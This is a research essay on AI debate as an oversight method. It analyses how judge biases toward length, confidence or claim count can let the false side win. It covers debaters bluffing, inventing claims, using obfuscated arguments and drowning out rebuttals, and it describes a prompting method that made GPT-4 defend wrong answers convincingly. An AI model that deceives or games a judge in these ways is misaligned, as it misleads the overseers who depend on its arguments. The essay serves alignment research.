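Studying records of trained debates has the opposite defect. If the false side leads by one unit of style in every debate, an analyst can see that the judge is right half the time but cannot tell why. A judge with e = 1 and β = 1 would behave this way, and so would an unbiased judge who could not use the evidence at all. Because the false side always has the same lead in these records, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of style from the effect of truth. The analyst would have to intervene, for instance by trimming the longer speech and asking the judge again.

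Whether a judge's errors correlate with truth depends on both the judge and the debaters. Two developers could use the same judge, with the same measured preference for length, and find that this preference favours falsehood in one project but does no harm in the other.

### What a judge who knows about the gap can do

So far the judge has kept rewarding style without noticing who uses it. A judge who learns that the false side writes three times as much as the true side can treat length as a sign of falsehood. This works perfectly at first, because the true side's speeches are 150 words long and the false side's are 450.

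But the false side can just as easily stop at 150 words. Once it learns to, the lengths match, so length carries no information and the true side wins 73% of the time on its evidence alone. The judge's knowledge of the gap has restored the cancellation, but it gave perfect accuracy only until the debaters adapted. The judge also has to keep distrusting long speeches after they have disappeared. If it stops because it sees only matched lengths, the false side has a reason to start padding again.

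Penalizing length for its own sake can backfire. Suppose that each debater has a natural length, the one it would choose if the judge didn't care about length, and that s_i measures its departure from that length in either direction, with departures as hard to make as before. Let the judge dislike length as strongly as it used to like it, so that β is −1. Since the loss depends on β², P is again 0.5. The false side now wins by being more concise. This could happen if a debater with real evidence loses something with every sentence it cuts, while a debater with none can be as brief as the judge likes. The false side benefits because it can adapt to the judge more easily, whether the judge prefers long or short arguments. If a style is otherwise unrelated to the truth, the best weight for the judge to give it is zero.

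Length is often informative about the truth, though, because a debater with more evidence has more to report. Ignoring it would then waste information. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses this kind of problem. People in its model differ in their natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, and in their gaming ability, which determines how easily they can push the action higher. An observer wants to know the natural action but sees only the result, and can't tell whether a high value reflects substance or gaming. As the stakes rise, the observer learns more from the action about people's gaming ability and less about their natural action.

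In debate, the natural action might be the length of speech that a debater's evidence warrants, and gaming ability might be the debater's skill at padding. If all debaters had the same gaming ability, they would all pad by the same amount and the observer could subtract it, as in the cancellation result. Training harder against a judge corresponds to raising the stakes, so the model predicts that length becomes a worse guide to substance as training goes on, even if it started as a good one.

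The same economists work out what the observer should do in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019). A person with natural action η and gaming ability γ produces x = η + mβγ, where β is the weight the observer gives to x and m measures how easy x is to manipulate. The observer's estimate of η is βx plus a constant. In their numerical example m is 1, and η and γ vary equally and independently. Their formula for the observer's loss then gives these mean squared errors when gaming ability averages zero:

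| How the judge sets the weight on length | Weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 0 | 1.00 |
| Naive, uses the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-fits the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The naive judge learns how much weight to give length from speeches written when length brought no reward. A weight of 1 is correct for those speeches. Once the debaters respond to that weight, the judge does no better than if it had ignored length, and it does worse if they lengthen their speeches on average.

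A judge who notices this and re-fits the weight to the new speeches arrives at 0.5. The lower weight discourages padding, so length becomes more informative and the next re-fit gives 0.8. Padding then returns, the weight drops to 0.61, and it continues to rise and fall until it settles at about 0.68. At that point the judge is making the best use of the speeches it sees, but its weight is still causing some of the padding.

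Committing to a lower weight improves on this because 0.68 already fits the data best, so a small cut makes the estimate only slightly worse, while the reduction in padding improves the information straight away. But the lower weight is hard to stick to. With a weight of 0.59, the speeches would justify one of 0.74, so a judge who looks only at the debate in front of it will always have reason to trust length more than it should.

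These figures assume that gaming ability is unrelated to substance, but the worry about debate is that the side with less to say is better at padding. Frankel and Kartik think such a negative correlation is plausible for online sellers, since those who pay for fake reviews may also cut corners on their products. If the correlation is −0.5 and the rest of the example is unchanged, any weight above 2 makes longer speeches a sign of less substance. The judge should still give the measure less weight than repeated re-fitting would eventually produce, but not always less than a naive judge would. When gaming is mild and the correlation is strongly negative, padding by the weaker side narrows the differences between speeches without reversing them, so the judge should give those differences more weight than a naive judge would.

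The model differs from debate in that its observer estimates a quantity for each person separately, while a debate judge compares two speeches, knowing that they defend opposite answers. Its conclusion about commitment probably still applies. A judge model that developers freeze during training gives length the same weight whatever the debaters do, a commitment that a human judge would struggle to keep. But unless someone chose that weight to allow for gaming, the judge most likely learned it from text that nobody wrote to please this judge, and freezing it commits the judge to something close to the naive rule.

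## What binds a truthful debater, and what a lie costs

If a style the judge prefers is easier for the false side to adopt than for the true side, the judge's errors start to favour falsehood. The usual explanation for this difference is that a truthful debater has fewer speeches to choose from than one that will say anything.

If the judge reacts to each speech in a fixed way, the truthful debater's shorter list of possible speeches can't contain a more persuasive one than the liar's longer list. Truthfulness therefore never raises a debater's chance of winning, and it lowers that chance whenever the most persuasive speech is untruthful. The exception is a judge who knows which debater is truthful and trusts it more, but in an ordinary debate the judge can't tell. This reasoning applies only to two debaters defending the same answer. A truthful debater with the right answer and a liar with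 the wrong one choose from different lists, and the truthful debater's list may still contain the most persuasive speech.

A truthful debater can also deceive the judge. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines lying by the accepted meaning of a message and deception by how the audience interprets it, and concludes that deception doesn't require lying. Besides padding its argument, a truthful debater can leave out awkward facts and dwell on vivid ones, but it can't invent evidence or claim more certainty than it has.

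### Bluffing for the right answer

A debater that merely happens to defend the true answer gives up nothing. Suppose answer A is true, and both debaters think it 70% likely. The evidence edge is 1, and the judge likes confidence, with β = 0.5 for every ten percentage points a debater claims. A truthful defender of A says 70%, a truthful defender of B says 30%, and a bluffer on either side says 100%. The logistic model then gives the true side these chances of winning:

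| | False side truthful (30%) | False side bluffs (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| True side truthful (70%) | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| True side bluffs (100%) | 0.99 | 0.73 |

The worry that truthfulness is a handicap applies to the top right cell, where the judge is usually wrong. That cell isn't an equilibrium, because each side does better by bluffing, whatever its opponent does. Two debaters trained only to win should therefore both bluff and end up at 0.73. This removes the asymmetry between them, but every correct verdict then rewards a speech that claimed more certainty than the debater had, so training teaches bluffing even when the judge is right.

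The path training takes to equilibrium may also matter. If both debaters start out truthful, bluffing would raise the false side's chance of winning from 5% to 62%, but the true side's only from 95% to 99%, so the false side has much more reason to bluff first. Training could therefore pass through the top right cell, where only the false side bluffs, and a developer who stopped there would have a judge that is wrong 62% of the time.

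Self-play probably shortens that transition. Because one network plays both sides, once it learns to bluff for B it can also bluff for A. In principle, the network could learn to bluff only when it classifies its answer as wrong. But the reward discourages bluffing for a correct answer only if that bluffing loses debates.

Prompts often give both debaters the same instructions. In their 2026 study of human and AI judges, Carro and colleagues told every debater to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric", to treat winning as the primary objective and never to concede. Kenton and colleagues wrote a prompt for a "misaligned" critic whose only goal is a wrong verdict. The prompt tells this critic to invent a plausible error if the solution is correct and to defend the solution if it is wrong. A test that lets one debater deceive the judge and asks the other to be truthful creates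 the asymmetry by design. That can be a useful stress test, but it doesn't show that ordinary training would produce the same asymmetry.

### What holds a liar back

A lie helps a debater only if it goes unexposed often enough. For example, if an unexposed lie raises a debater's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and an exposed one lowers it by 40, lying helps on average when the chance of exposure is below one in three. The same calculation applies to both sides, since a debater with the right answer can also make a false statement and get caught. The sides differ mainly in how much they gain from lying, because a debater with plenty of good evidence has less need to invent more.

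Lying is risky partly because a lie has to fit the known facts. Irving and colleagues describe a game in which two people argue about whether a photograph, which they can see but the judge can't, shows a cat or a dog. Alice truthfully says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to defend "dog", says it is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and Bob then has to invent something else that fits everything said so far. Each debater may also reveal one pixel, so Alice can wait until Bob commits to a colour and then prove him wrong. In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it "extremely difficult to lie" to a judge this way, provided the players knew what they were doing.

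In their digit experiment with six pixels, the judge was 88.9% accurate when the liar had to name its false digit in advance, and 74.4% accurate without that rule. With four pixels, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 59.7% when the rule was removed. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, since any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for a liar who hadn't named a digit. Still, a liar who can change its story during the game is harder to beat.

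The opponent has every reason to look for contradictions, because in a zero-sum game it gains whatever the liar loses. According to *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, a debater can lose an exchange by contradicting its own answer or an earlier commitment, or by saying something specific enough for the judge to check. A liar can avoid all of these by staying vague. Direct questions in cross-examination prevent this, but only if the judge penalizes evasive replies. Irving and colleagues also suggest letting each debater read the other's internal activations, which they think would make deliberate lies trivial to discover, though not necessarily to refute.

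People who lie also risk their reputation. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) lists lost credibility and future influence among the consequences of misreporting. AI debaters mostly avoid this risk because each debate is a separate game and the judge doesn't remember earlier ones. Getting caught can hurt them only within the debate, by making the judge doubt their other claims, and it may not do even that. Irving and colleagues imagine a debater who makes one emotionally convincing point and one weaker point. If the opponent shows that the weaker point was misleading, the judge may still believe the emotional one.

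### Is lying harder than refuting a lie?

Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and their example of counting primes shows why it might hold.

Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below one million, which is one too many. Bob asks her to split the count between the lower and upper halves of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime. Bob has refuted a claim about a million numbers by showing the judge at most a few dozen figures.

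This works because the judge can reliably judge the last step and lets it decide the whole debate. Both are substantial assumptions about a human judge or a language model. The judge has to follow the argument down to the disputed step and accept the result even if it contradicts a prior belief. A single exposed flaw must also be enough to lose the debate, which Irving and colleagues note people may find unintuitive. Finally, the argument must end in a fact that neither debater can fake. For example, debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

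Many questions can't be settled by checking a single step. If a conclusion rests on several weak pieces of evidence, a debater can discredit any one of them without showing that the conclusion is wrong. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it. The debate then depends on honest statements of confidence, which are hard to check because the judge can't see what a debater believes.

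Even where the claim is true, it applies only to lies, and a debater can pad an argument or write fluently without lying. In the logistic model, the difficulty of lying is a reason to expect a positive evidence edge, but not a reason to expect the two sides to use equal amounts of style.

### When nobody lies and the false answer wins

Kovařík and Carey assume that lying never benefits a debater. In their "feature debate", a world is a long list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, and the answer to a question is a quantity that depends on them. Two debaters each give a numerical answer, then take turns revealing one feature at a time for N rounds. Kovařík and Carey exclude lies about features, reasoning that an opponent could point one out and the judge could check and punish it. The judge knows how likely each world was at the start, updates on every feature it sees, and ignores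 the fact that the debaters chose which ones to show. Each debater's score is how far the opponent's answer is from the judge's final estimate, minus how far its own answer is.

In one example, every feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the question is whether the first four are all 1. In this case they are, so the true answer is 1. The truthful debater reveals one of the four in each round, while the other debater, who has answered 0, reveals features unrelated to the question.

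| Rounds | Judge's estimate | True side's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.75 |
| 2 | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With fewer than three rounds, the false answer wins, even though every statement in the debate is true. Letting the debaters choose their own answers doesn't help. In a two-round debate the judge will end at 0.25, so both debaters do best by answering 0.25, which is badly wrong.

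The false side wins here because its opponent has more to prove. If one of the four features is 0, the advantage reverses, because the true answer is then 0 and its defender can prove it by revealing that feature. Whether a limit on speech favours truth therefore depends on the question as well as on the debaters' honesty. Kovařík and Carey also construct questions on which a debater can stall by revealing an unlikely problem that the opponent needs at least one more turn to explain away.

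Their results on when truth wins follow the same pattern. If the answer depends on no more than N features, either debater can reveal them all, and the judge reaches the truth. If it depends on even one more, the worst-case error is as large as possible. Debate does better when the features are independent pieces of evidence, because each side then presents its strongest ones, but it can still mislead the judge if it ends too soon. Suppose the true side has ten facts worth 0.5 each in log-odds, the false side has two worth 2 each, and the judge starts out undecided. All twelve facts together give the true answer a probability of 0.73. After two rounds, the judge has heard both of the false side's facts but only two of the true side's, and the probability is 0.05. It returns to 0.5 only after eight rounds.

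To model a biased judge, Kovařík and Carey suggest replacing the judge's correct starting beliefs with mistaken ones, and they warn that their worst cases might then become the norm. In the four-feature question, for example, a judge who wrongly thinks each feature has only a 20% chance of being 1 ends a two-round debate at 0.04 instead of 0.25. Four rounds would still bring this judge to 1, because every relevant feature would have been revealed. Full disclosure can therefore correct a bias in what the judge expects. Feature debate can't represent a bias towards style, because the judge sees only feature values, not speeches.

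### What happens when lying has a price

Lying is usually possible but costly. Kartik (2009) models this situation in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. A sender knows a quantity t between 0 and 1 and tells a receiver that it is x. The receiver then chooses an action, which the sender wants to be higher than the truth warrants. Exaggerating costs the sender kC(x, t), which grows increasingly fast as x moves away from t. This cost might come from the risk of an audit, the work of falsifying records or a dislike of lying, and k scales it.

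In Kartik's main example, the sender wants the receiver's estimate to be too high by an amount b, and the cost of exaggerating is k(x − t)². In equilibrium, a sender whose true value is not too high makes the claim x that satisfies

t = x − (b/k)(1 − exp(−kx/b)).

With b = 0.25 and k = 1, a sender whose true value is 0.5 claims 0.74. The receiver expects this much exaggeration and works back to 0.5. But the sender can't stop exaggerating, because if it claimed 0.5, the receiver would assume that was exaggerated too and infer a true value of 0.28. Senders with true values above about 0.66 all claim 1, so the receiver can't tell them apart.

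Raising the penalty for lying reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. With k = 4, a sender with t = 0.5 claims 0.56, and the receiver would read a truthful claim of 0.5 as 0.44. If we treat t as the strength of a debater's case, truthful debaters are at a disadvantage even with an unbiased judge, because a sensible judge who is used to exaggeration will underrate anyone who doesn't exaggerate. The smaller the penalty, the more the judge underrates them.

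Kartik also shows that a receiver's gullibility can restrain a sender much as a cost of lying does, because a large exaggeration might push the receiver further than the sender wants. A debater rewarded for its chance of winning doesn't face this restraint, because convincing the judge more strongly never hurts it.

Vaccari adds an opponent to Kartik's single-sender setting. Both senders are informed, they want opposite decisions, and each incurs a larger penalty for a larger misstatement. Misreporting still happens in every equilibrium. In the equilibria he considers plausible, each sender sometimes tells the truth and sometimes misreports. Both are always truthful when one option is far better than the other, presumably because the penalty for a lie big enough to change the decision would exceed the value of winning. Competition therefore works best in easy cases. How each sender misreports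 depends directly on its opponent's penalties and stakes, and only indirectly on its own, so a developer who penalizes one debater's lies may also change how the other one lies.

Adding an opponent who loses little by lying can even make decisions worse. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (Sanesi and Vaccari, 2026) compares a single biased source with two biased in opposite directions. The second source challenges the first but adds distortions of its own. If the two sources are otherwise alike, adding the second improves the receiver's decisions, at least under the paper's method for choosing among the many possible equilibria. More generally, adding the second source helps if it loses enough by misreporting. By the same reasoning, adding a critic to an AI adviser is most clearly an improvement when the critic is likely to lose the debate if it raises false objections.

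### Arguing for what one believes

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tried to measure directly whether sincerity helps. They asked four language models 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and treated a model's most common answer as its belief. They dropped every question where rewording changed any model's answer, leaving 145.

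The models then debated one another, with three turns each of about 200 words, while a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged. In the main format, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each model argued both positions against every opponent. Carro and colleagues gave the debaters Elo ratings. OpenAI's o3 rated highest at 110.7, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at −35.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash at −88.3. They then rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and debates in which it did not. All four rated higher when they defended what they believed.

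But another model, GPT-5-chat, preferred the insincere arguments. It compared unlabelled pairs of arguments on the same question, one for and one against the belief of the model that wrote both. It more often rated the argument against the belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported (p < 0.0001 for each). The sincere arguments were slightly less aggressive. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes more effort and so may produce more elaborate arguments, as it does in people, but they doubt that the comparison carries over to AI.

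A simpler explanation is that the judge, Haiku, already agreed with the debaters' beliefs. Many of the questions have a conventional answer, such as whether a judge should take a bribe or a personal trainer should lie about certifications, and Haiku and the four debaters probably give that answer most of the time. Haiku picked the same position in 84.5% of its repeated verdicts on a question, regardless of who argued or how well. Each model argued both positions, so no model got all the easy ones, but a model defending its own belief would still usually be on the side Haiku already favoured. This would explain how the sincere arguments could win more debates even though another judge rated them lower. The study is therefore weak evidence that lying is hard.

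Carro and colleagues offer better evidence on whether beliefs restrain debaters. Before some debates, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with a model's belief, then let the model choose which position to defend. The models often switched to the position they expected the judge to like, but rarely switched when they had no description of the judge. Letting debaters choose their answers therefore doesn't ensure that they argue for what they believe. Even without debate training, an instruction to persuade was often enough to make these models give up their own view.

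### Debaters that give themselves away

Developers train most language models to be honest, which can make truth look like a bigger advantage in debate than it is. A model defending an answer it knows to be wrong may admit the error, hint at it or argue so weakly that the judge notices. This behaviour, which researchers call self-defeating, was a common problem in the work that led to Khan and colleagues' finding that debaters are more persuasive when defending correct answers.

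Even a modest rate of such behaviour can distort the results. Suppose the false side gives itself away in 30% of debates and loses all of them, and the true side wins 60% of the rest. The true side then wins 72% overall, so an experimenter would measure an advantage of 22 points over chance. Against a competent liar, the advantage is only 10 points. The other 12 come from the liar's incompetence and would disappear once it learned not to give itself away.

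In a small test in 2024, GPT-4 defended wrong answers to abstract algebra questions but by default revealed that the answers were wrong, even when instructed to stick to them. A different series of prompts nearly eliminated the problem by having the model list mistakes that could lead to the wrong answer, choose one, and write a full solution containing it, as a confident student would. The model could already argue for a wrong answer, and needed only a request that didn't seem like a request to lie. The test did not measure how much of the true side's advantage would remain against these better arguments.

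People may show a similar effect. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports an experiment in which human persuaders did significantly better when arguing for true claims, while language models did not. One possible reason is that people find it hard to deceive. If so, some of the evidence that true claims win arguments between people reflects how badly people lie, and may not apply to an AI that lies well.

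Honesty training thus handicaps whichever debater has to defend a falsehood. The false side gains the most if training to win removes that handicap, so experiments with untrained debaters are likely to overstate how well the true side will do after such training. A fairer test would first make sure that the false side argues as fluently and persistently as the true side, and then compare their win rates.

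## Can the false side make more use of a preference for length?

A judge may favour longer speeches for their length alone or for the extra facts and arguments they tend to contain. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) gave an early definition of verbosity bias that covers only the first case, a preference for the longer of two equally good answers. The difference matters in debate because a truthful debater can always add words but may run out of relevant facts.

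### Liking filler and liking completeness

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five language models for both preferences. For 50 questions, a model wrote a short answer (64 words on average) and then an expanded version (178 words on average) meant to add elaboration but no new facts. A judge with no preference for length should have called these pairs ties. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

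For another 25 pairs, Soumik took full answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length. In these pairs the longer answer really was more complete.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer when the extra text is filler | Chose the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
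| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

A judge that simply preferred length would also do well on the cut answers, so the last column is weak evidence about Llama and the Gemini models. It is more informative about GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which rewarded extra length when it added content but not when it was filler.

Claude's bias against padding is small, though, and with only 50 pairs it could be chance. It also depended on the prompt. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step before deciding, Claude's score rose from −0.12 to +0.06 and GPT-4o's from −0.04 to +0.26. The test is also flawed because the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length, but their longer answer wasn't the padded one. All five models are also old, so a developer would have to test the judge and prompt they plan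 to use.

These scores give a rough estimate of β in the logistic model. If we split ties evenly, Llama chose the longer answer 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62% of the time. The longer answer had about 114 extra words, so β is roughly 0.8 per hundred words for Llama and 0.4 for Flash. The earlier example, in which the true side ran out of things to say, assumed 0.5. But the judges here compared separate answers, and length may matter less or more to a judge who has read two debaters attack each other.

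### Longer speeches inside a debate

Khan and colleagues tested length in actual debates. They told debaters based on Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, then entered the resulting six players in a tournament over 291 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They ranked the players by Elo, a chess rating system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each beats the other. Ratings rose notably with the number of words.

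They read this as a bias towards long arguments, which is plausible, but the test doesn't separate the effect of filler from that of completeness. A 300-word argument has room for more quotations and more replies to the opponent. The test also doesn't show which side gains from length, because each rating combined a player's results on both sides. The ratings could have risen in the same way if the extra words had helped only the true side or only the false one. In their main tournament, however, Khan and colleagues rated each debater separately for correct and incorrect answers. Doing the same at each length would have come close to answering this section's question.

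To enforce the 150-word limit in their main experiments, they asked every debater for 100 words and rejected arguments shorter than 70 or longer than 150. They left this margin because models miss word targets, and Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than requested. To get enough valid arguments, they generated three candidates for each one they needed and shortened overlong ones when too few qualified.

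Lengthening both sides' arguments seems to do little harm when the judge is good. In one trial with human judges, Khan and colleagues compared arguments of 80 to 110 words with arguments of 300 to 350. Across this and their other human trials with GPT-4 debaters, people judged between 86% and 92% of debates correctly, so tripling the length probably didn't change accuracy much. Extra rounds also lengthen both sides' cases. With up to six rounds, a GPT-4-Turbo judge stayed accurate, while a weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo judge became significantly less accurate after the second round. This fits the idea that padding can make evidence harder to find even when both sides pad equally, at least for a judge who struggles to follow a long exchange.

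### Why falsehood may fill space more cheaply

One argument for a length gap is that a truthful debater can report only the relevant truths it knows, which eventually run out, while a liar can always invent another witness or exception. Another is that a claim often takes fewer words than its refutation. For example, a debater can say in a few words that an experiment failed to replicate, but its opponent may need a paragraph to explain which replication that was, what it tested and why it doesn't bear on the question.

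Suppose a false claim takes 15 words and its rebuttal takes 60. If each side gives a 150-word speech, the false side can make ten claims. The true side can rebut two of them and use its remaining 30 words for two claims of its own, which leaves eight false claims unanswered.

A word limit doesn't prevent this. Both speeches are 150 words long, so the style gap measured in words is zero. The advantage comes from the number of claims, and it affects the verdict if the judge is impressed by how many each side makes. If the evidence edge is 1 and each unanswered claim moves the judge's log-odds by an eighth of a unit, eight such claims make the debate even.

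The true side doesn't have to spend its words on rebuttals, however. Sixty words can remove one false claim or add four true ones. If the judge just counts the claims that nobody has refuted, and true claims also take 15 words each, the true side has these options:

| How the true side spends 150 words | True claims made | False claims left standing |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuts two claims and makes two | 2 | 8 |
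| Rebuts one claim and makes six | 6 | 9 |
| Rebuts nothing and makes ten | 10 | 10 |

The more it ignores its opponent, the better it does. But the last row requires ten relevant truths, and a debater who knows only six has to use the second row and is still behind. Training with such a judge would also lead both debaters to stop answering each other, which is a serious problem because the method relies on each debater to expose the other's errors.

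The figures of 15 and 60 words are illustrative, and searches turned up no measurement of the real ratio. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) points out that fake news is cheap to produce because it requires no reporting, and that corrections often fail to reach the people who believed it. Neither point carries over well to debate, because a language model uses about as much computation on a true sentence as on a false one of the same length, and the judge reads both speeches. The difference in the number of words each side needs does carry over, and it depends a good deal on the question.

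Whether the false side can make more use of a preference for length can depend on the question being debated. The debaters might be arguing about whether a ten-line proof is valid, what a character did in a long story that the judge hasn't read, or whether a blockade or a bad harvest caused a famine.

### Padding with true but idle detail

A truthful debater could have written Soumik's expanded answers, since they were supposed to contain no new facts. If the judge rates answers higher for filler, as Llama did, both sides can add as much as the rules allow.

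Padding with true detail is especially easy in a debate about the long story, because the text supplies almost endless material. Khan and colleagues' stories had a median length of about 7,000 tokens, or several thousand words, and a debater could use at most 450 words over three rounds. Both sides in the famine debate can also pad their arguments with real statistics and letters. A ten-line proof offers less material, but a debater can still restate each step at length, and a judge who likes filler will reward it.

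Irrelevant detail doesn't help with a judge who rewards completeness. Describing the weather in the story makes the true side's speech longer without making its case any fuller. An invented motive or conversation does make the false side's case look fuller, and a judge who can't check it has no reason to treat it as filler. Claude's preference for content is more sensible than Llama's preference for length, but it may be easier for the false side to exploit. Both sides can pad their speeches equally, while a preference for content favours the side that can keep inventing it.

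We can't tell from Soumik's experiment how often this would happen, because its longer answers were either padded or more complete. A more useful test for debate would be whether a judge prefers a complete, accurate answer or a longer one that contains plausible but made-up claims.

### Detail that the judge can check

True accounts may also contain more that a judge can verify. In Khan and colleagues' debates, debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. GPT-4-Turbo judges did worse with arguments alone than with the usual mixture of arguments and quotations, because a debater defending the wrong answer could lie more easily. They did much better with quotations alone.

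On these stories, verified text favoured the true side, and free argument favoured the false side by comparison. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that the true side has more checkable detail to offer. It suggests that the kind of text a debater uses may matter more than the amount. Extra length should help the true side if it consists of verified quotation, but may well help the false side if it consists of assertion.

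The advantage depends on a checker, because without one an invented quotation works as well as a real one. Conversation alone doesn't seem to be a good substitute. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* found that persuaders did better with true claims only when their listener started out very confident.

Verified detail also has to help the judge tell which answer is right. In the famine debate, both sides can quote authentic documents, so all their quotations would pass an automated check. In the debate about the proof, the judge can already see every line, so the true side has no further detail to add.

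### Exposing one invention

A liar who makes ten claims gives its opponent ten chances to catch it. If exposing one invented claim makes the judge doubt the others, the rebuttal weakens the liar's case by much more than the loss of that claim alone.

Suppose the judge halves the weight of the liar's remaining claims each time the true side exposes an invention. In the first row of the table above, the true side exposes two inventions, so the liar's eight surviving claims count as two, which ties with the true side's two claims. In the second row, one exposure reduces the liar's nine surviving claims to the equivalent of four and a half, so the true side wins with six. The two sides would tie in that row if an exposure cut the weight by only a third. If the judge reacts this strongly, a truthful debater with a few good points and one good rebuttal can therefore beat a liar with many inventions.

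Judges don't always react this way. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges to trust only verified quotations, but the judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway. If a judge can see that a quotation failed the check and still gives it some credence, it may not doubt the debater's other claims.

The threat of exposure is strongest for the long story, where a made-up quotation is plainly a fabrication and makes the debater who used it look dishonest. It is much weaker for the famine, because a careful false side can offer one-sided interpretations of real documents instead of inventing them. The opponent can disagree with those interpretations but can't catch anyone lying. For the proof, the debater's reputation hardly matters, because a wrong step invalidates the proof whatever the judge thinks of the debater.

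### One decisive refutation

If a single refutation settles the question, the other claims don't matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) supports this to some extent. It compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer without an opponent. The whole improvement in the judges' verdicts came from the critic's first message, and later rebuttals didn't change it. Once the judge had seen the criticism and was willing to check it, more advocacy rarely changed the outcome, so such a judge gives debaters little reason to keep talking. More rounds also didn't help when the critic was no better than the judge or when the judge didn't check the criticism.

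A short proof is the ideal case for refutation, because one invalid step is enough to reject it and a debater who finds that step can point to it in a sentence. The refutation may even be shorter than the claim, although refuting a claim usually takes more words than making it.

A decisive quotation can do the same for the long story, if the true side finds it. Khan and colleagues reviewed the 12% of debates that their human judges got wrong. In 67% of these, the true side used the evidence poorly, and the story often contained a passage that would have proved its answer or disproved one of its opponent's claims. In 26%, the true side didn't respond adequately to its opponent's arguments. In another 26%, possibly including some of the same debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation. Most of these failures seem to come from a lack of skill rather than from having too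 few words, so training might fix them, but it would presumably also make the false side better at drawing attention away from the decisive passage.

Length gives the false side a real advantage when neither debater can find the flaw in its argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* calls such arguments obfuscated. In classic forms of debate, a debater who can't identify a flaw in the opponent's argument loses, so a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. A long proof has more steps that could contain an error than a short one, and a true side that knows the conclusion is false may still be unable to point to the bad step. The famine debate is even harder for the true side, because historians rarely settle such questions with one fact. The true side has to answer many claims of moderate weight, and the difference between 15 words and 60 matters most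 there.

### Does the false side actually write more?

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that directly compares true-side and false-side speeches by length or number of claims. Several experiments come close, but each fixes or confounds something the comparison would need to measure.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one copy of a model explained the correct answer to a factual question in a neutral tone, a second forcefully defended a known falsehood, and a third judged them, with no rebuttals. Both speakers had the same word limit, which ranged from 30 to 300 words. For most of the five small models tested, the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts was lowest at limits of 90 to 120 words. With longer speeches, Mistral 7B was misled more, two other models were misled slightly more at 300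 words, and Phi-4 14B stayed fairly steady.

They suggest that very short answers lack the detail a judge needs, and that long ones leave more room for emotive language to influence the judge. The false side's inventions may also have contributed. The limit was only a maximum, and the truthful speaker was prompted to be concise, so the false side may have written more as the limit rose. But only the false side was trying to persuade, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from that of tone.

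*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) tests a length gap more directly, in a setup where one AI agent makes a decision after hearing from several others. When the experimenters lengthened the adversarial agents' explanations from one sentence to three paragraphs, the deciding agent did worse. The size of the effect varied with the task, and one model, Qwen2.5 14B, did much worse even on questions whose text made the answer clear. This is evidence that a length gap would do damage if one arose, but it doesn't show that one arises by itself, because the experimenters created the gap, as Liu and colleagues did in the verbose versions of their detective debates.

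*CRAwDAD* (2025) found an unplanned difference in reply length, though between two models rather than between true and false sides. The models debated questions about cause and effect until they agreed. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 100 characters or fewer in 1,412 of its 6,247 replies, compared with 11 of 5,986 for Qwen3. It was also worse at changing its opponent's mind, even when it had the right answer, probably in part because its replies were so short. Its hidden reasoning was about as long as Qwen3's, so it had more to say but left it out of its replies. A true side can therefore write less than its opponent out of habit rather than because truthfulness limits it, and training to win would probably remove the habit.

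Training pushes at least some debaters to write more, as Kenton and colleagues saw when their critic grew verbose. But the critic's job was to attack every solution, right or wrong, so this doesn't show that the false side pads more than the true side.

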